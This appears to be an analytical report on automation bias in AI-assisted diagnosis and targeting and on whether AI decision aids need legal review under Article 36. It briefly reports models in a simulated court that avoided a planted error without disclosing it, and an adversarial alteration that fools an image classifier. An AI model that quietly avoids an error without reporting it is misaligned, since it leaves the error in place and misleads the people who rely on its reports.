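The most direct experiment on professionals comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

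Physicians with the error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases. For those with the flawed advice, the figures were 73.3% and 76.1%. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the planted errors reduced correct first choices on the other three from about 90% to about 62%. Consulting the model was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group did so.

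The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show how much of the gap came from following bad advice and how much from missing good advice. Everyone in the trial had 20 hours of training, so it can't show that the training was useless, only that it didn't make physicians immune to automation bias.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured unaided performance by first asking 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. For each question, the physicians then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources and could keep or change their own. The model's mistakes were genuine rather than planted. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

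In the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31. The outcome seems to have depended on the citations. Physicians kept the right answer in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the model's wrong answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they saw no such support. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have rated a source more generously because the model's answer had already convinced them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which citations were associated with less over-reliance. Both results make sense if citations reduce over-reliance when they expose an error but increase it when they appear to support the wrong answer.

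People may not be able to tell whether an AI's influence has made them more or less accurate. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the students whose accuracy stayed the same did.

The evidence on lawyers is less direct. Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a randomised study of about 100 law students, in which those who used AI to combine several legal sources into one memo did 50% to 70% better than those who didn't. They also did better on a later task without AI. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that at the end, all the students had 20 minutes to revise a memo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. The researchers planted no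 errors, so the study doesn't measure how well students catch them. Practising lawyers have missed AI errors. Scientific American mentions dismissed appeals and fines in its account of people who trusted AI despite knowing it could be wrong.

The closest experiment on intelligence work is by Nitzl and colleagues. Twenty-nine German soldiers, most of them on a master's course in intelligence, had 30 minutes to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria from 50 news articles. The 14 who had the AI functions of a tool called deepCOM scored significantly higher than the 15 who didn't, mainly on short factual questions. The groups didn't differ significantly on questions that required weighing conflicting accounts. The experiment measured whether the tool was useful but didn't test whether the soldiers followed its mistakes.

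### What carries over to a targeting cell

A targeting cell is the group of staff who build and check target files. Like the physicians, its members are trained and receive plausible advice on cases with incomplete evidence. But the physicians had the whole case in front of them and could form their own view from experience. A targeting officer may know a site only through a file that the software helped to assemble, and so have less independent knowledge with which to recognize a wrong answer.

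The officer may also have less time than the physicians in Pakistan, who averaged over twelve minutes a case. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathologists using AI advice that didn't come from a language model, and found that the advice influenced them more under time pressure. An enemy may also plant misleading evidence, which diagnostic trials don't include.

Other differences favour the targeting cell. Several people, including a lawyer, may see a file before a commander approves it, whereas the physicians worked alone. As in the military experiments, the advice the physicians received was wrong unrealistically often, so the size of the effect doesn't apply to targeting. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Still, the finding that expertise and a course on AI don't reliably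 protect people from a well-written mistake does apply.

### Using a model to check a nomination

The same technology could improve review. A model can read every document in a file, list the dates, point out contradictions and set out the case against a strike, much faster than an analyst could. A junior analyst who would hesitate to contradict a colonel can ask the model for those objections. Pfaff recommends using several models alongside human judgement and keeping a formal way to dissent.

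Researchers have tested parts of this idea outside the military. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is good evidence that such cues can help, but the trial tested the two together and so can't show how much the traffic-light rating contributed.

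Models can also resist other people's errors in a file. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) describes a simulated court in which eight models played judges and received a submission with a planted error, along with the correct record. They adopted the error in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%), though they may sometimes have remembered the case from training instead of checking the record.

The models openly corrected the error in only 9% of rulings, or 25% when told that doing so was their duty. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 53% and 84%. A model that avoids a mistake without reporting it keeps one summary accurate but leaves the mistake in the database, where the Minab school's wrong label remained for years.

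In a US Air Force planning experiment called DASH 3, AI systems produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of those from the best systems were viable, according to the Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable. This compares the best machines with typical people, and it isn't clear that the machines were language models. Breaking Defense (2026) adds that the team saw no hallucinations (invented content), but that planning algorithms in other recent Air Force tests had made subtle errors. DASH 3 tested producing plans, which is a different skill from finding problems in a target file.

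Adding more models doesn't help much if all of them read the same outdated file.

### An invented target summary

In this invented example, a language model has read the file on a warehouse and produced the following summary for the approving officer:

> Satellite imagery shows four military lorries and a radio mast in the warehouse yard. An informant reported last month that lorries deliver to the site at night. The target list records the warehouse as an active supply depot. The nearest school is 900 metres away.

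Every sentence in the summary is accurate, but the satellite image is 14 months old. The enemy brigade left ten months ago. A relief organisation now stores food in the building, and the lorries that come at night belong to it. Nobody has updated the target list. Analysts say an image "shows" something however old it is, and the reference to "last month" in the next sentence makes the whole summary sound recent.

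| What the reviewer does | Would it catch the missing date? |
|---|---|
| Asks the model how confident it is | No. The summary is accurate, so even a well-calibrated model could express high confidence. |
| Asks a second model whether the summary is accurate | Probably not, because it is. |
| Generates the summary again | Perhaps. Another version might include the date, but the reviewer would have to notice the difference. |
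| Checks each sentence against its source | Only if the reviewer also looks at the date on the image. |
| Asks the model for the case against the strike | Quite possibly, if the date is in the files that the model can read. |
| Asks for the date of every source and opens the image record to confirm it | Yes. |
| Orders a new image | Yes, and it would also show that the military lorries and the mast have gone. |

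The date shows that the file contains no recent evidence of military use. It doesn't prove that the warehouse is civilian, so the staff would need newer information to settle the question. Reading a date takes seconds, but getting a new image could take hours, and the commander may lose an opportunity to strike if the warehouse turns out to be a military target.

The wording of the reviewer's question also matters. Even a question that seems like a good test, such as "What is our latest evidence of military use?", might lead a model to answer with last month's report of lorries because that passage appears to fit. The reviewer would have to open the report to see that the informant never said whose lorries they were.

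## Whether a decision aid is a weapon, means or method of warfare

An officer who receives the warehouse summary has to notice the missing date alone, perhaps in a hurry. If a review had been required, lawyers and testers could have found months earlier that the model tends to drop dates. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", but lawyers disagree about whether that phrase covers software that only gives advice.

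### What Article 36 requires

The duty begins when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts something new, so most of the review takes place in peacetime. The state must determine whether any international law that binds it would prohibit using the item "in some or all circumstances". *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains that, under this wording, the state must not field the item if every use would be unlawful, but can field it with conditions if only some uses would be.

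The realistic result of reviewing a targeting aid is a set of conditions on its use, because it is hard to think of software whose every use would be unlawful. A reviewer might require analysts to open the source reports before they nominate a target, or forbid using the aid in districts where its records are old. Buchan suggests several conditions for AI systems in general, including direct human control at all times. A decision aid already formally meets that condition, so imposing it would not reduce automation bias.

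The treaty leaves the review procedure to each state. Some states have standing committees, others assign the review to a defence ministry official, and in principle a commander with a legal adviser could do it in the field. Buchan doubts that a commander could review a complex AI system this way, because the reviewer has to understand its training and test results and will need engineers to explain them.

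More than 170 states are party to the Protocol. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews. That figure presumably includes the United States and Israel, which are not party to the treaty, so at most about one party in ten is known to do what the article requires. States usually keep their reviews secret, so the real number may be higher. But a 2015 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) concluded that the vast majority of states had no procedure for reviewing weapons.

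### Whether the duty binds states outside the treaty

Customary law binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. To show that a rule is customary, lawyers look for widespread practice and a belief that the law requires it. This is difficult when nearly every state has joined a treaty on the subject, because their conduct may only show that they are following the treaty. Lawyers call this problem the Baxter paradox, after the American jurist Richard Baxter.

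International courts have sometimes avoided the paradox by treating very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of custom by itself. The argument is stronger when successive treaties contain the same rule, and a duty to review new weapons appeared as early as the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Buchan sees two obstacles. Most parties don't seem to carry out reviews, so their conduct is poor evidence that they feel bound to. The conduct of states outside the treaty should count most, but only two of them are known to review weapons.

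Neither the United States nor Israel accepts that customary law requires it to review weapons. The United States reviews them under Pentagon policy and has stated that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that legal reviews were "the best instrument" for making sure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but did not call them a customary duty.

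The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) derives the same duty from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires every state "to respect and to ensure respect" for international humanitarian law. The ICRC argues that a state can't do this without reviewing its new weapons. Buchan agrees up to a point. On this view, the duty would be narrower than the one in Article 36. A state would have to review an item before fielding it, but it wouldn't have to start at the study stage, and it would need to check only humanitarian law.

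Much of the argument about the word "means" therefore has no direct legal consequence for the two countries whose AI-supported targeting is best documented. It matters more for their allies and for any other party to the Protocol that buys similar software, because Article 36 covers what a state buys as well as what it develops. NATO acquired a version of Maven in 2025, and every NATO member except the United States and Turkey is party to the Protocol.

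### Weapon, weapon system, means and method

The Protocol defines none of these terms, so lawyers rely on military manuals, statements by governments and a few influential articles.

On the usual view, a weapon is an instrument that can carry out an attack. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". France, Germany, Japan and some other states treat certain cyber operations as attacks even if they damage only data or the working of a network, and Buchan concludes that code written for such an operation can be a weapon. A targeting aid damages nothing itself, so few lawyers would call it a weapon on its own.

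A weapon system includes the parts that make the weapon work. In a joint paper for UN talks in 2017, the Netherlands and Switzerland included any component that is an "integral element" of the weapon, such as a targeting sensor installed in a missile system. Buchan applies this idea to Iron Dome, the Israeli air-defence system, which identifies an incoming rocket, predicts where it will land and fires an interceptor in one unbroken sequence. On this reading, the whole of Iron Dome is a weapon system. With Lavender, the software that scored people in Gaza, the sequence is interrupted when an analyst receives a name. A 1979 US Army regulation, since replaced, was narrower, counting only components "having a direct injuring or damaging effect".

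Lawyers used to treat "means of warfare" as a synonym for weapons. Most now use a definition from a 2003 article by Justin McClelland, a British military lawyer. Under this definition, means are items of equipment that are not weapons but have "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force". A tanker aircraft that refuels bombers is a plausible example.

A method of warfare is a way of using weapons or means. Examples include high-altitude bombing and, in Buchan's view, attacking with a swarm of AI-enabled drones. The Netherlands and Switzerland limit the term to the structural use of a weapon and exclude the particular tactics that troops adopt in the field. The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews, written by Kathleen Lawand, also includes the ways forces are supposed to use a weapon under their doctrine, tactics, rules of engagement and operating procedures. The difference could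 matter for decision aids. A headquarters' standing procedure of approving every target above a certain confidence score easily fits the guide's wording, but a Dutch or Swiss lawyer would first have to decide whether the procedure was structural.

### The argument for reviewing targeting aids

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Means of warfare include equipment that is not a weapon but has a direct effect on a force's offensive capability.
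2. Software that helps a force find, check or rank its targets has such an effect.
3. A state bound by Article 36 must therefore review such software when it is new.

The article's wording supports the first premise. It lists weapons, means and methods separately, and "means" would add nothing if it were only a synonym for "weapon". McClelland's definition is still one lawyer's proposal, however widely his colleagues have adopted it, and a state that prefers the older usage doesn't contradict the treaty's text.

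The second premise depends on what "direct" means. If it means that nothing comes between the equipment and the harm, a decision aid does not cause harm directly. In their SIPRI report *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe the harm from such aids as indirect, since a person has to accept the output and act on it before anyone gets hurt. By contrast, a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead straight to an attack.

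McClelland's definition, though, concerns the effect on the force's capability, and equipment can add to that directly even if a person decides on each strike. A headquarters that can prepare 500 targets a day is more capable of attacking than one that can prepare 50. In Stanley's statement to a court, the Pentagon credited Maven with enabling the first strikes of the Iran war, so the government would find it awkward to argue that the software had no direct effect on its offensive capability.

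Buchan accepts both premises. Lavender and Gospel help people identify enemy fighters and military buildings, and a third Israeli system, Where's Daddy?, tracks suspects to their homes. Buchan concludes that all three are means of warfare and that it makes no difference that people make the final decisions. Buchan also draws on a test that Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen proposed for SIPRI in 2017, which says that a surveillance system needs a review if it "collects and processes information used in the targeting process".

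The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska looked for a way to decide such cases without first settling what each term means. Klonowska examined how states use the three terms and drew out four criteria. An item needs a review if it

- poses a challenge to the application of international humanitarian law,
- is integral to military decision-making,
- has a significant impact on military operations, and
- contributes to critical offensive capabilities.

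A decision aid has to meet all four criteria. The first is the most useful because it ties the review to its purpose. A fuel gauge, for example, may be integral to an operation, but it doesn't make it harder to tell a soldier from a civilian. The other three contain words such as "integral", "significant" and "critical", which careful reviewers could easily interpret differently. The criteria are also Klonowska's own synthesis of the practice of a fairly small number of states, so a government can reject them without breaking any rule.

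According to Buchan, Klonowska implies that decision aids can be means of warfare but puts more weight on the conclusion that they are at least methods. Germany's 2016 regulation on legal reviews gives this some support. It counts planning, concepts and doctrines for military operations among the methods of warfare, and a headquarters that starts to build its target lists with a language model has arguably changed how it plans. This argument avoids the trouble over "direct". It also draws the reviewer's attention to how staff work with the software, which the experiments on automation bias suggest matters at least as much as the software's accuracy.

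### The argument for a narrower reading

Lawyers who would exclude decision aids from legal review can point out that the aid injures no one. Treaties on particular weapons ban them for what they do to people, as with poison gas or lasers designed to blind, so none of these bans could apply to a paragraph of text. In 2019 Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt similarly argued that hacking tools are neither weapons nor means of warfare, although an operation that uses them can be a method of warfare.

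This is right about bans on particular weapons, but Article 36 refers to any rule of international law that binds the state, including distinction and precautions. Suppose tests showed that an aid labels one in ten civilian buildings as military. A lawyer could reasonably conclude that a force relying on that label alone would break the law, and could make independent confirmation a condition of use.

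The second argument against reviewing decision aids is that a person makes the decision. The law already requires the commander to verify each target, and the Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available. If the commander approves an unlawful strike, the approval is the unlawful act, whatever document prompted it. On this view, also reviewing the document's author, whether a sergeant or a program, would add paperwork without improving protection.

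A human decision can't be enough to exclude something from review, because a person also decides when to fire a rifle, and nobody doubts that states must review rifles. A better argument is that a rifle carries out its user's decision, whereas an aid only offers information that its user is free to ignore. How free people are in practice depends on the evidence. The students in Skitka's study often followed wrong advice even with the correct reading in view, though the West Point cadets did so much less. An officer who has only the summary has less real freedom to ignore it.

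Blanchard and Bruun warn that in the worst case the operator approves recommendations passively and the aid becomes an autonomous weapon in practice. They also describe experimental programmes in which software connects to fire-control equipment and can cue a weapon automatically for the user. Such an aid begins to look like an integral element of a weapon system, so even a lawyer who reviews only weapon systems and their integral elements would have to consider it. A new connection installed after purchase can therefore change whether an aid counts as part of a weapon system.

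The third argument is that the wide reading has no clear limit. Commanders plan attacks with maps, weather forecasts, spreadsheets and email, all of which affect what a force can do. If each needed a legal review, the few states that have reviewers would use up their time on office software, and the reviews of actual weapons would get worse. This is a serious practical objection, and the phrase "information used in the targeting process" is open to it, because nearly everything on a headquarters' computers fits that description at some point.

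Finally, when a treaty is unclear, lawyers give weight to how the parties have applied it. Hardly any party has publicly applied this article to a decision aid, which at least makes it hard to argue that they all share the wide reading. The United States has one of the oldest review programmes in the world and limits it to weapons and weapon systems, but its practice counts for less here than that long history suggests because it isn't a party to the treaty.

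### Five tools

The table applies the two wide readings and the narrow one to particular tools to show how much they differ. It gives the likely verdict under each reading, and none of these verdicts is official.

| Tool | Direct effect on offensive capability? | Klonowska's four criteria? | Part of a weapon or weapon system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain map | No | No | No |
| Aircraft navigation aid | No | No | Only if it guides a munition |
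| Lavender | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model that summarises reports | Arguable | Yes, if staff decide from the summaries | No |
| Model that ranks targets | Yes | Probably | Only if it connects to a weapon's controls |

Buchan excludes software that maps terrain or helps aircraft and ships navigate. This partly answers the worry about maps and spreadsheets, but the reason for the exclusion isn't obvious. A bomber can't attack if it can't find its way, so navigation probably contributes more to offensive capability than any chatbot does. Planners also use terrain maps in targeting, so the 2017 SIPRI test seems to include them.

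A better explanation is that neither tool proposes a particular person or building as a target. By that test, a spreadsheet that tracks fuel would need no review, but one that scores suspects with a formula does the same job as Lavender and should be treated the same way. A digital map that marks schools and hospitals is a harder case. It proposes no targets, but if it leaves out a school, a planner may assume that nothing protected is there. The lists of protected sites that the Pentagon had stopped updating before the Minab strike had this weakness, and Klonowska's criteria would probably cover them even though they contain no AI.

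Lavender is the easiest case for the wide readings to cover, and the case where they differ most clearly from the narrow one. A state that reviews only weapons and weapon systems would have examined the bomb and the aircraft that dropped it, but would not have had to examine the software that supplied the target's name.

The two language-model tools are less straightforward. On McClelland's definition, the ranking tool probably needs a review more than the summarising tool does, because a ranking comes closer to telling the commander what to do. By Klonowska's first criterion, however, the summarising tool may be more dangerous, because a summary that leaves out the age of an image can hide the fact that a building is no longer a lawful target. If analysts have already verified every target on the list, a ranking changes only the order of lawful strikes. It could still distort the proportionality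 judgement by exaggerating a target's importance, and it could rush some files to the front of the queue.

Whether the summarising tool meets the other criteria depends on how staff use it. It is close to a search engine if analysts use it to find the right report and then read that report, but it becomes integral to the decision if the approving officer sees only the summary. The program is the same in both cases, so a lawyer could not tell which applies without asking about the procedure.

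The treaty's wording supports the wide reading for tools like Lavender, whose whole purpose is to produce targets. For a general tool that is sometimes used on target files, McClelland's definition is inconclusive, and a state could reasonably argue that it need not review the tool.

### What states have said

No state appears to have announced that it reviews decision aids as such. Denmark requires reviews of "all weapons, weapons systems and delivery systems", without mentioning software that produces a list. The Dutch and Swiss paper would include a sensor in a missile system, but it leaves open whether to include a sensor that sends its data to an analyst instead.

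States often classify their reviews, so their public statements don't reliably show what they do in private. A defence ministry may already send targeting software to its lawyers without announcing it. Some governments have become more open about their procedures. In 2022 Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States jointly proposed good practices for reviewing autonomous weapons, and in 2024 Australia published a guide to its own reviews. France has recommended that states exchange information on how they conduct reviews. Buchan notes that secrecy leads people to doubt whether states carry out reviews rigorously, or at all. A government could state whether its procedure covers decision aids without revealing anything about a particular system.

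### The American rules

The US Defense Department's law of war manual requires a legal review when the department acquires weapons or weapon systems, and its general acquisition policy uses the same terms. The department doesn't review means and methods as separate categories. Whether a decision aid needs a legal review in the United States therefore depends almost entirely on how broadly "weapon system" is defined.

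The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), adds rules for weapons that perform some functions by themselves. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists January 2023 as the latest update. Breaking Defense reported that the update lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. It added ethical principles, a flowchart of decisions that officials must work through and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits.

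The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may still alert the operator to possible targets and prioritize selected targets, functions that seem much like Maven's. However, the directive covers these functions only as part of a weapon system, and it expressly excludes unarmed platforms. Because Maven does not fire weapons, it seems to fall outside the directive even when it ranks targets for the officer who will order the strike.

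Many guided weapons count as semi-autonomous. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that commanders who authorise the use of such weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The Department of Defense directive can therefore govern the firing of a missile without covering the software that put the target on the list.

Its account of failure has a similar gap. One of its purposes is to reduce the chance of "unintended engagements". The 2012 definition of that term, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covers damage to people or objects that operators "did not intend to be the targets", such as when a missile locks on to the wrong vehicle. The definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage, but it does not easily fit a case where staff deliberately put a building on the target list because a record was wrong.

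On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year from then on (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). No news report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force.

The memorandum asks for an update to the directive that reflects fast-changing AI, respects the chain of command and leads to the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems, but it doesn't tell the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision support. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes much further and proposes treating the software-run kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring platforms such as Maven within the rules. CSIS accepts that the Pentagon would have to change its definitions first, which supports the view that the present ones don't cover it. Just Security's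 *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tighter definitions within the existing structure, because people already use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. Widening "weapon system" to include a chain of databases and chatbots would close a gap in the rules, but it could add to that confusion.

The same memorandum replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had set minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI in national security, whether or not the software was part of a weapon. The White House ordered a new policy on governing AI in national security systems within the same 90 days, and that policy could cover decision aids without classifying them as weapons.

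The memorandum's instructions on acquisition mainly concern speed. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to revise their procurement rules so that they could quickly acquire the most advanced models from several suppliers. The memorandum also requires testing and compliance with the law, but it doesn't mention a legal review of models that staff will use to choose targets. A language model could therefore pass security and performance checks and reach a targeting cell through the ordinary software-buying process without a lawyer ever considering how it might affect a commander's judgement.

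The Pentagon also has general guidelines for responsible AI, which could fill part of the gap if programmes follow them. A congressional watchdog found in October 2026 that some don't always follow them closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included weapons for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage.

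Congress has considered a more direct approach. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described a version of the annual defence bill that would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill would also write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving them. The planning rule would cover a model that drafts strike options, whether or not lawyers classed it as a weapon. But the text doesn't define what human judgement must involve, so an officer who approves every recommendation after a glance could claim to have exercised it.

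## Reviewing a model that has no fixed purpose

If a state accepts that it must review the language model in its targeting software, its lawyers still have to decide what to examine. A general-purpose model gets its purpose from whoever sets it up, unlike a missile, which comes with a stated purpose.

### The model, the system or the use

The lawyers could examine the model as the supplier delivers it. They could instead examine the configured system, which includes the model, its written instructions, its data sources and the other programs it can use. Or they could examine a particular use, such as one headquarters approving strikes based on the system's summaries.

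The choice would have mattered for the hypothetical warehouse summary, which left out the age of a satellite image. The model might drop dates whenever it shortens text. Or the system might cause the omission, because an instruction limits summaries to 80 words or the software passes on image reports without the date field. Either way, the omission becomes dangerous only if the approving officer doesn't open the image record.

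| What the lawyers review | What they would probably catch | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model | Habits that appear in many tasks, such as inventing facts or agreeing with the user | A word limit, an old database or a missing date field |
| Configured system | Errors that come from the instructions, data and connections | An officer who approves a strike without opening the sources |
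| Particular use | Staff who lack the time, skill or documents to check | Faults that this headquarters hasn't met yet, and uses elsewhere |

Reviewing the bare model takes the least work, because every unit can share the results. The Pentagon already does something similar. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, describes how the department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before anyone may use it in operations. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with human responses. A lawyer could use the results of these security and performance tests, but would still have to answer the legal question.

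Even a lawyer reviewing "the bare model" would have to specify the version, because one name can cover several with different safeguards. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, while national security users had a separate version, Claude Gov, with different safeguards.

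The wording of Article 36 favours reviewing the configured system rather than the bare model. It requires states to determine whether the "employment" of a weapon, means or method would break the law, and a bare model has no employment until someone assigns it a task. But reviewing only the system would also be too narrow. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that Israel's Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass a formal review. In their view, the main problem was how the army used the two systems, whose huge output of possible targets changed the speed and scale of its work.

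Lawyers at a defence ministry can't review every use in advance, and the legal adviser on each operation has to advise on the particular strike. The most workable thing to review is therefore the configured system for a stated use, with limits on that use. "Maven with model X" is too vague, so the description needs to include the use, as in "Maven with model X, summarising reports for analysts who also have the originals", which a tester can try out and a commander can follow.

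### From office work to target lists

A reviewer judges the normal or expected use of an item and ignores possible misuse. This rule makes sense for rifles, since any rifle can be used to kill a prisoner and a review that counted such crimes would ban them all. The rule is harder to apply to a model that a defence ministry buys to draft letters and translate documents. No weapons lawyer would have a reason to review that purchase, but six months later a busy officer could paste thirty target files into the same program and ask which ones matter most.

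If the rules forbid using the program to rank targets, an officer who does so has misused it. But if colleagues copy the idea and their commander comes to expect a ranked list every morning, ranking targets has become a normal use, regardless of the uses listed in the purchase documents and even though nobody decided to acquire a targeting aid.

Assaad and Dorsey write that Maven began as a tool for analysing video and that operators began using it for targeting through experimentation. They call this "intention creep" and argue that a system whose function has changed may need a new review because the old one no longer covers it.

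Buchan discusses a similar case, in which a state develops surveillance software for the police and then sees a use for it in war. The duty to review begins once the state determines that the software has a military application. That works if a ministry makes the decision, but the habit of using a language model can spread among headquarters staff without any such decision.

Managers can also widen the expected use without consulting anyone in procurement. An unnamed US official told Vincent that staff must run every product through AI "at least once" before bringing it to the official's office. The official was talking about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot platform, and didn't mention targeting. The same order from an intelligence chief would immediately make an office tool part of the targeting process.

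A state cannot review a general-purpose model for everything it might do. It could instead approve the model for a list of uses and treat the first request to use it on target files as the adoption of something new, which Article 36 covers. Someone would have to notice that request. Software that blocks target files in the office version, or a log that a lawyer reads, might make sure of this, but a line in the user agreement won't.

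### When a changed system counts as new

Article 36 applies only to new items. Buchan argues that an existing item becomes new again after a material change, and gives two examples. Software that passively defends a state's own networks needs another review if the state modifies it to pursue attackers into their networks. An AI-enabled drone doesn't need one if engineers only make it smaller and lighter to save fuel. Britain's stated policy appears stricter, because it requires a further review after any change in a system's use or capability.

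Australia's 2024 guide goes further, extending the review of autonomous weapons from inception through acquisition and into service. Buchan also cites Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, three legal scholars who argued in a 2023 article that reviews should continue throughout a system's life. Buchan rejects this view because, under the material-change test, a system needs a new review only if it has changed in an important way. The Australian passage concerns weapons that select and engage targets themselves, so applying it to a decision aid extends the idea.

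The two approaches would treat four common changes to a targeting aid as follows.

| Change | Material-change test | Continuing review |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version replaces the old one | Probably a new review, but the difference may be unclear until someone tests it | Repeat the tests before the switch and track errors afterwards |
| Staff change an instruction | A new review if "summarise" becomes "recommend", probably none for a shorter word limit | Test both changes, since a shorter limit could remove dates |
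| Engineers add a data source | A new review if the source changes what the system is for or how reliably it works | Check the source at the start, then check whether its records stay current |
| The system gains permission to act through other software | A new review, by analogy with the network-defence example | Review the permission first, then monitor what the system does with it |

They agree most clearly about permission to act. A model that drafts a strike order for an officer to send does a different job from one that can send the order itself, and this difference is clear without an experiment.

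The material-change test is harder to apply to a language model than to a drone, because an engineer can tell from the drawings that a lighter drone will do the same job. Nobody can tell from a new model's design whether it will leave out more dates than the last one, so the lawyer needs test results to decide whether the change is material. Producing those results involves much of the work of a new review. Testers would need roughly 2,300 files for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that an error rate has doubled from 1% to 2%.

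The Pentagon seems likely to change models often. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the industry leader changes every month, "maybe every week". If Maven offers its users several models and replaces each twice a year, reviewers will face frequent material changes, and the two approaches will differ less in practice.

Language models need repeated legal review more because the systems around them change than because the models do. A deployed model can be part of a system whose instructions and data change daily. Assaad and Dorsey make the common argument that one review before deployment is no longer enough because machine-learning models can change and adapt afterwards. That argument is weaker for language models. The California court found it undisputed that a deployed Claude model is static, meaning that it can't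 degrade or change by itself and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it.

The conditions in which a system is used can change even if the system doesn't. Records grow older, the fighting moves to a city that the testers never considered, and an enemy learns what kind of document misleads the software. In Buchan's survey of the risks, an attacker alters a school bus so that an image classifier mistakes it for a military vehicle. A reviewer who waits for the system to be modified would miss these changes. Buchan would require a new review if the state's legal obligations changed, but that covers only changes in the law.

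Continuing review could overload the reviewers. Fewer than 20 states are known to review weapons at all, and they have few specialists. If those specialists had to approve every edited instruction, they would probably start doing so without much thought, which is the problem the review was supposed to prevent.

A sensible compromise is to decide in advance what checks each kind of change requires. The original approval could name the model version and its instructions. It could then require the full set of tests for a new model, a shorter set for a new instruction, and a lawyer for any permission for the model to act. Participants at a 2023 expert meeting that Buchan cites made a related point about autonomous weapons. If users and their legal advisers know the conditions under which reviewers approved a system, they can tell whether a new situation calls for another review or only for ordinary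 legal advice.

### The evidence reviewers need

The quality of a legal review is limited by the evidence available, and no single organisation has everything that reviewers of a targeting aid need. They need to know roughly what the developer trained the model on, how the configured system performs in conditions like those of the operation, and how it has failed so far. They also need someone at the supplier who will answer questions.

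The supplier knows the most about the training data. Reviewers could never read it all, but they could ask whether it contained much material in the languages of the region where the model would be used. They could also ask whether it contained the test questions, because a model can score well on questions it was trained on. Suppliers have commercial reasons to say little about either.

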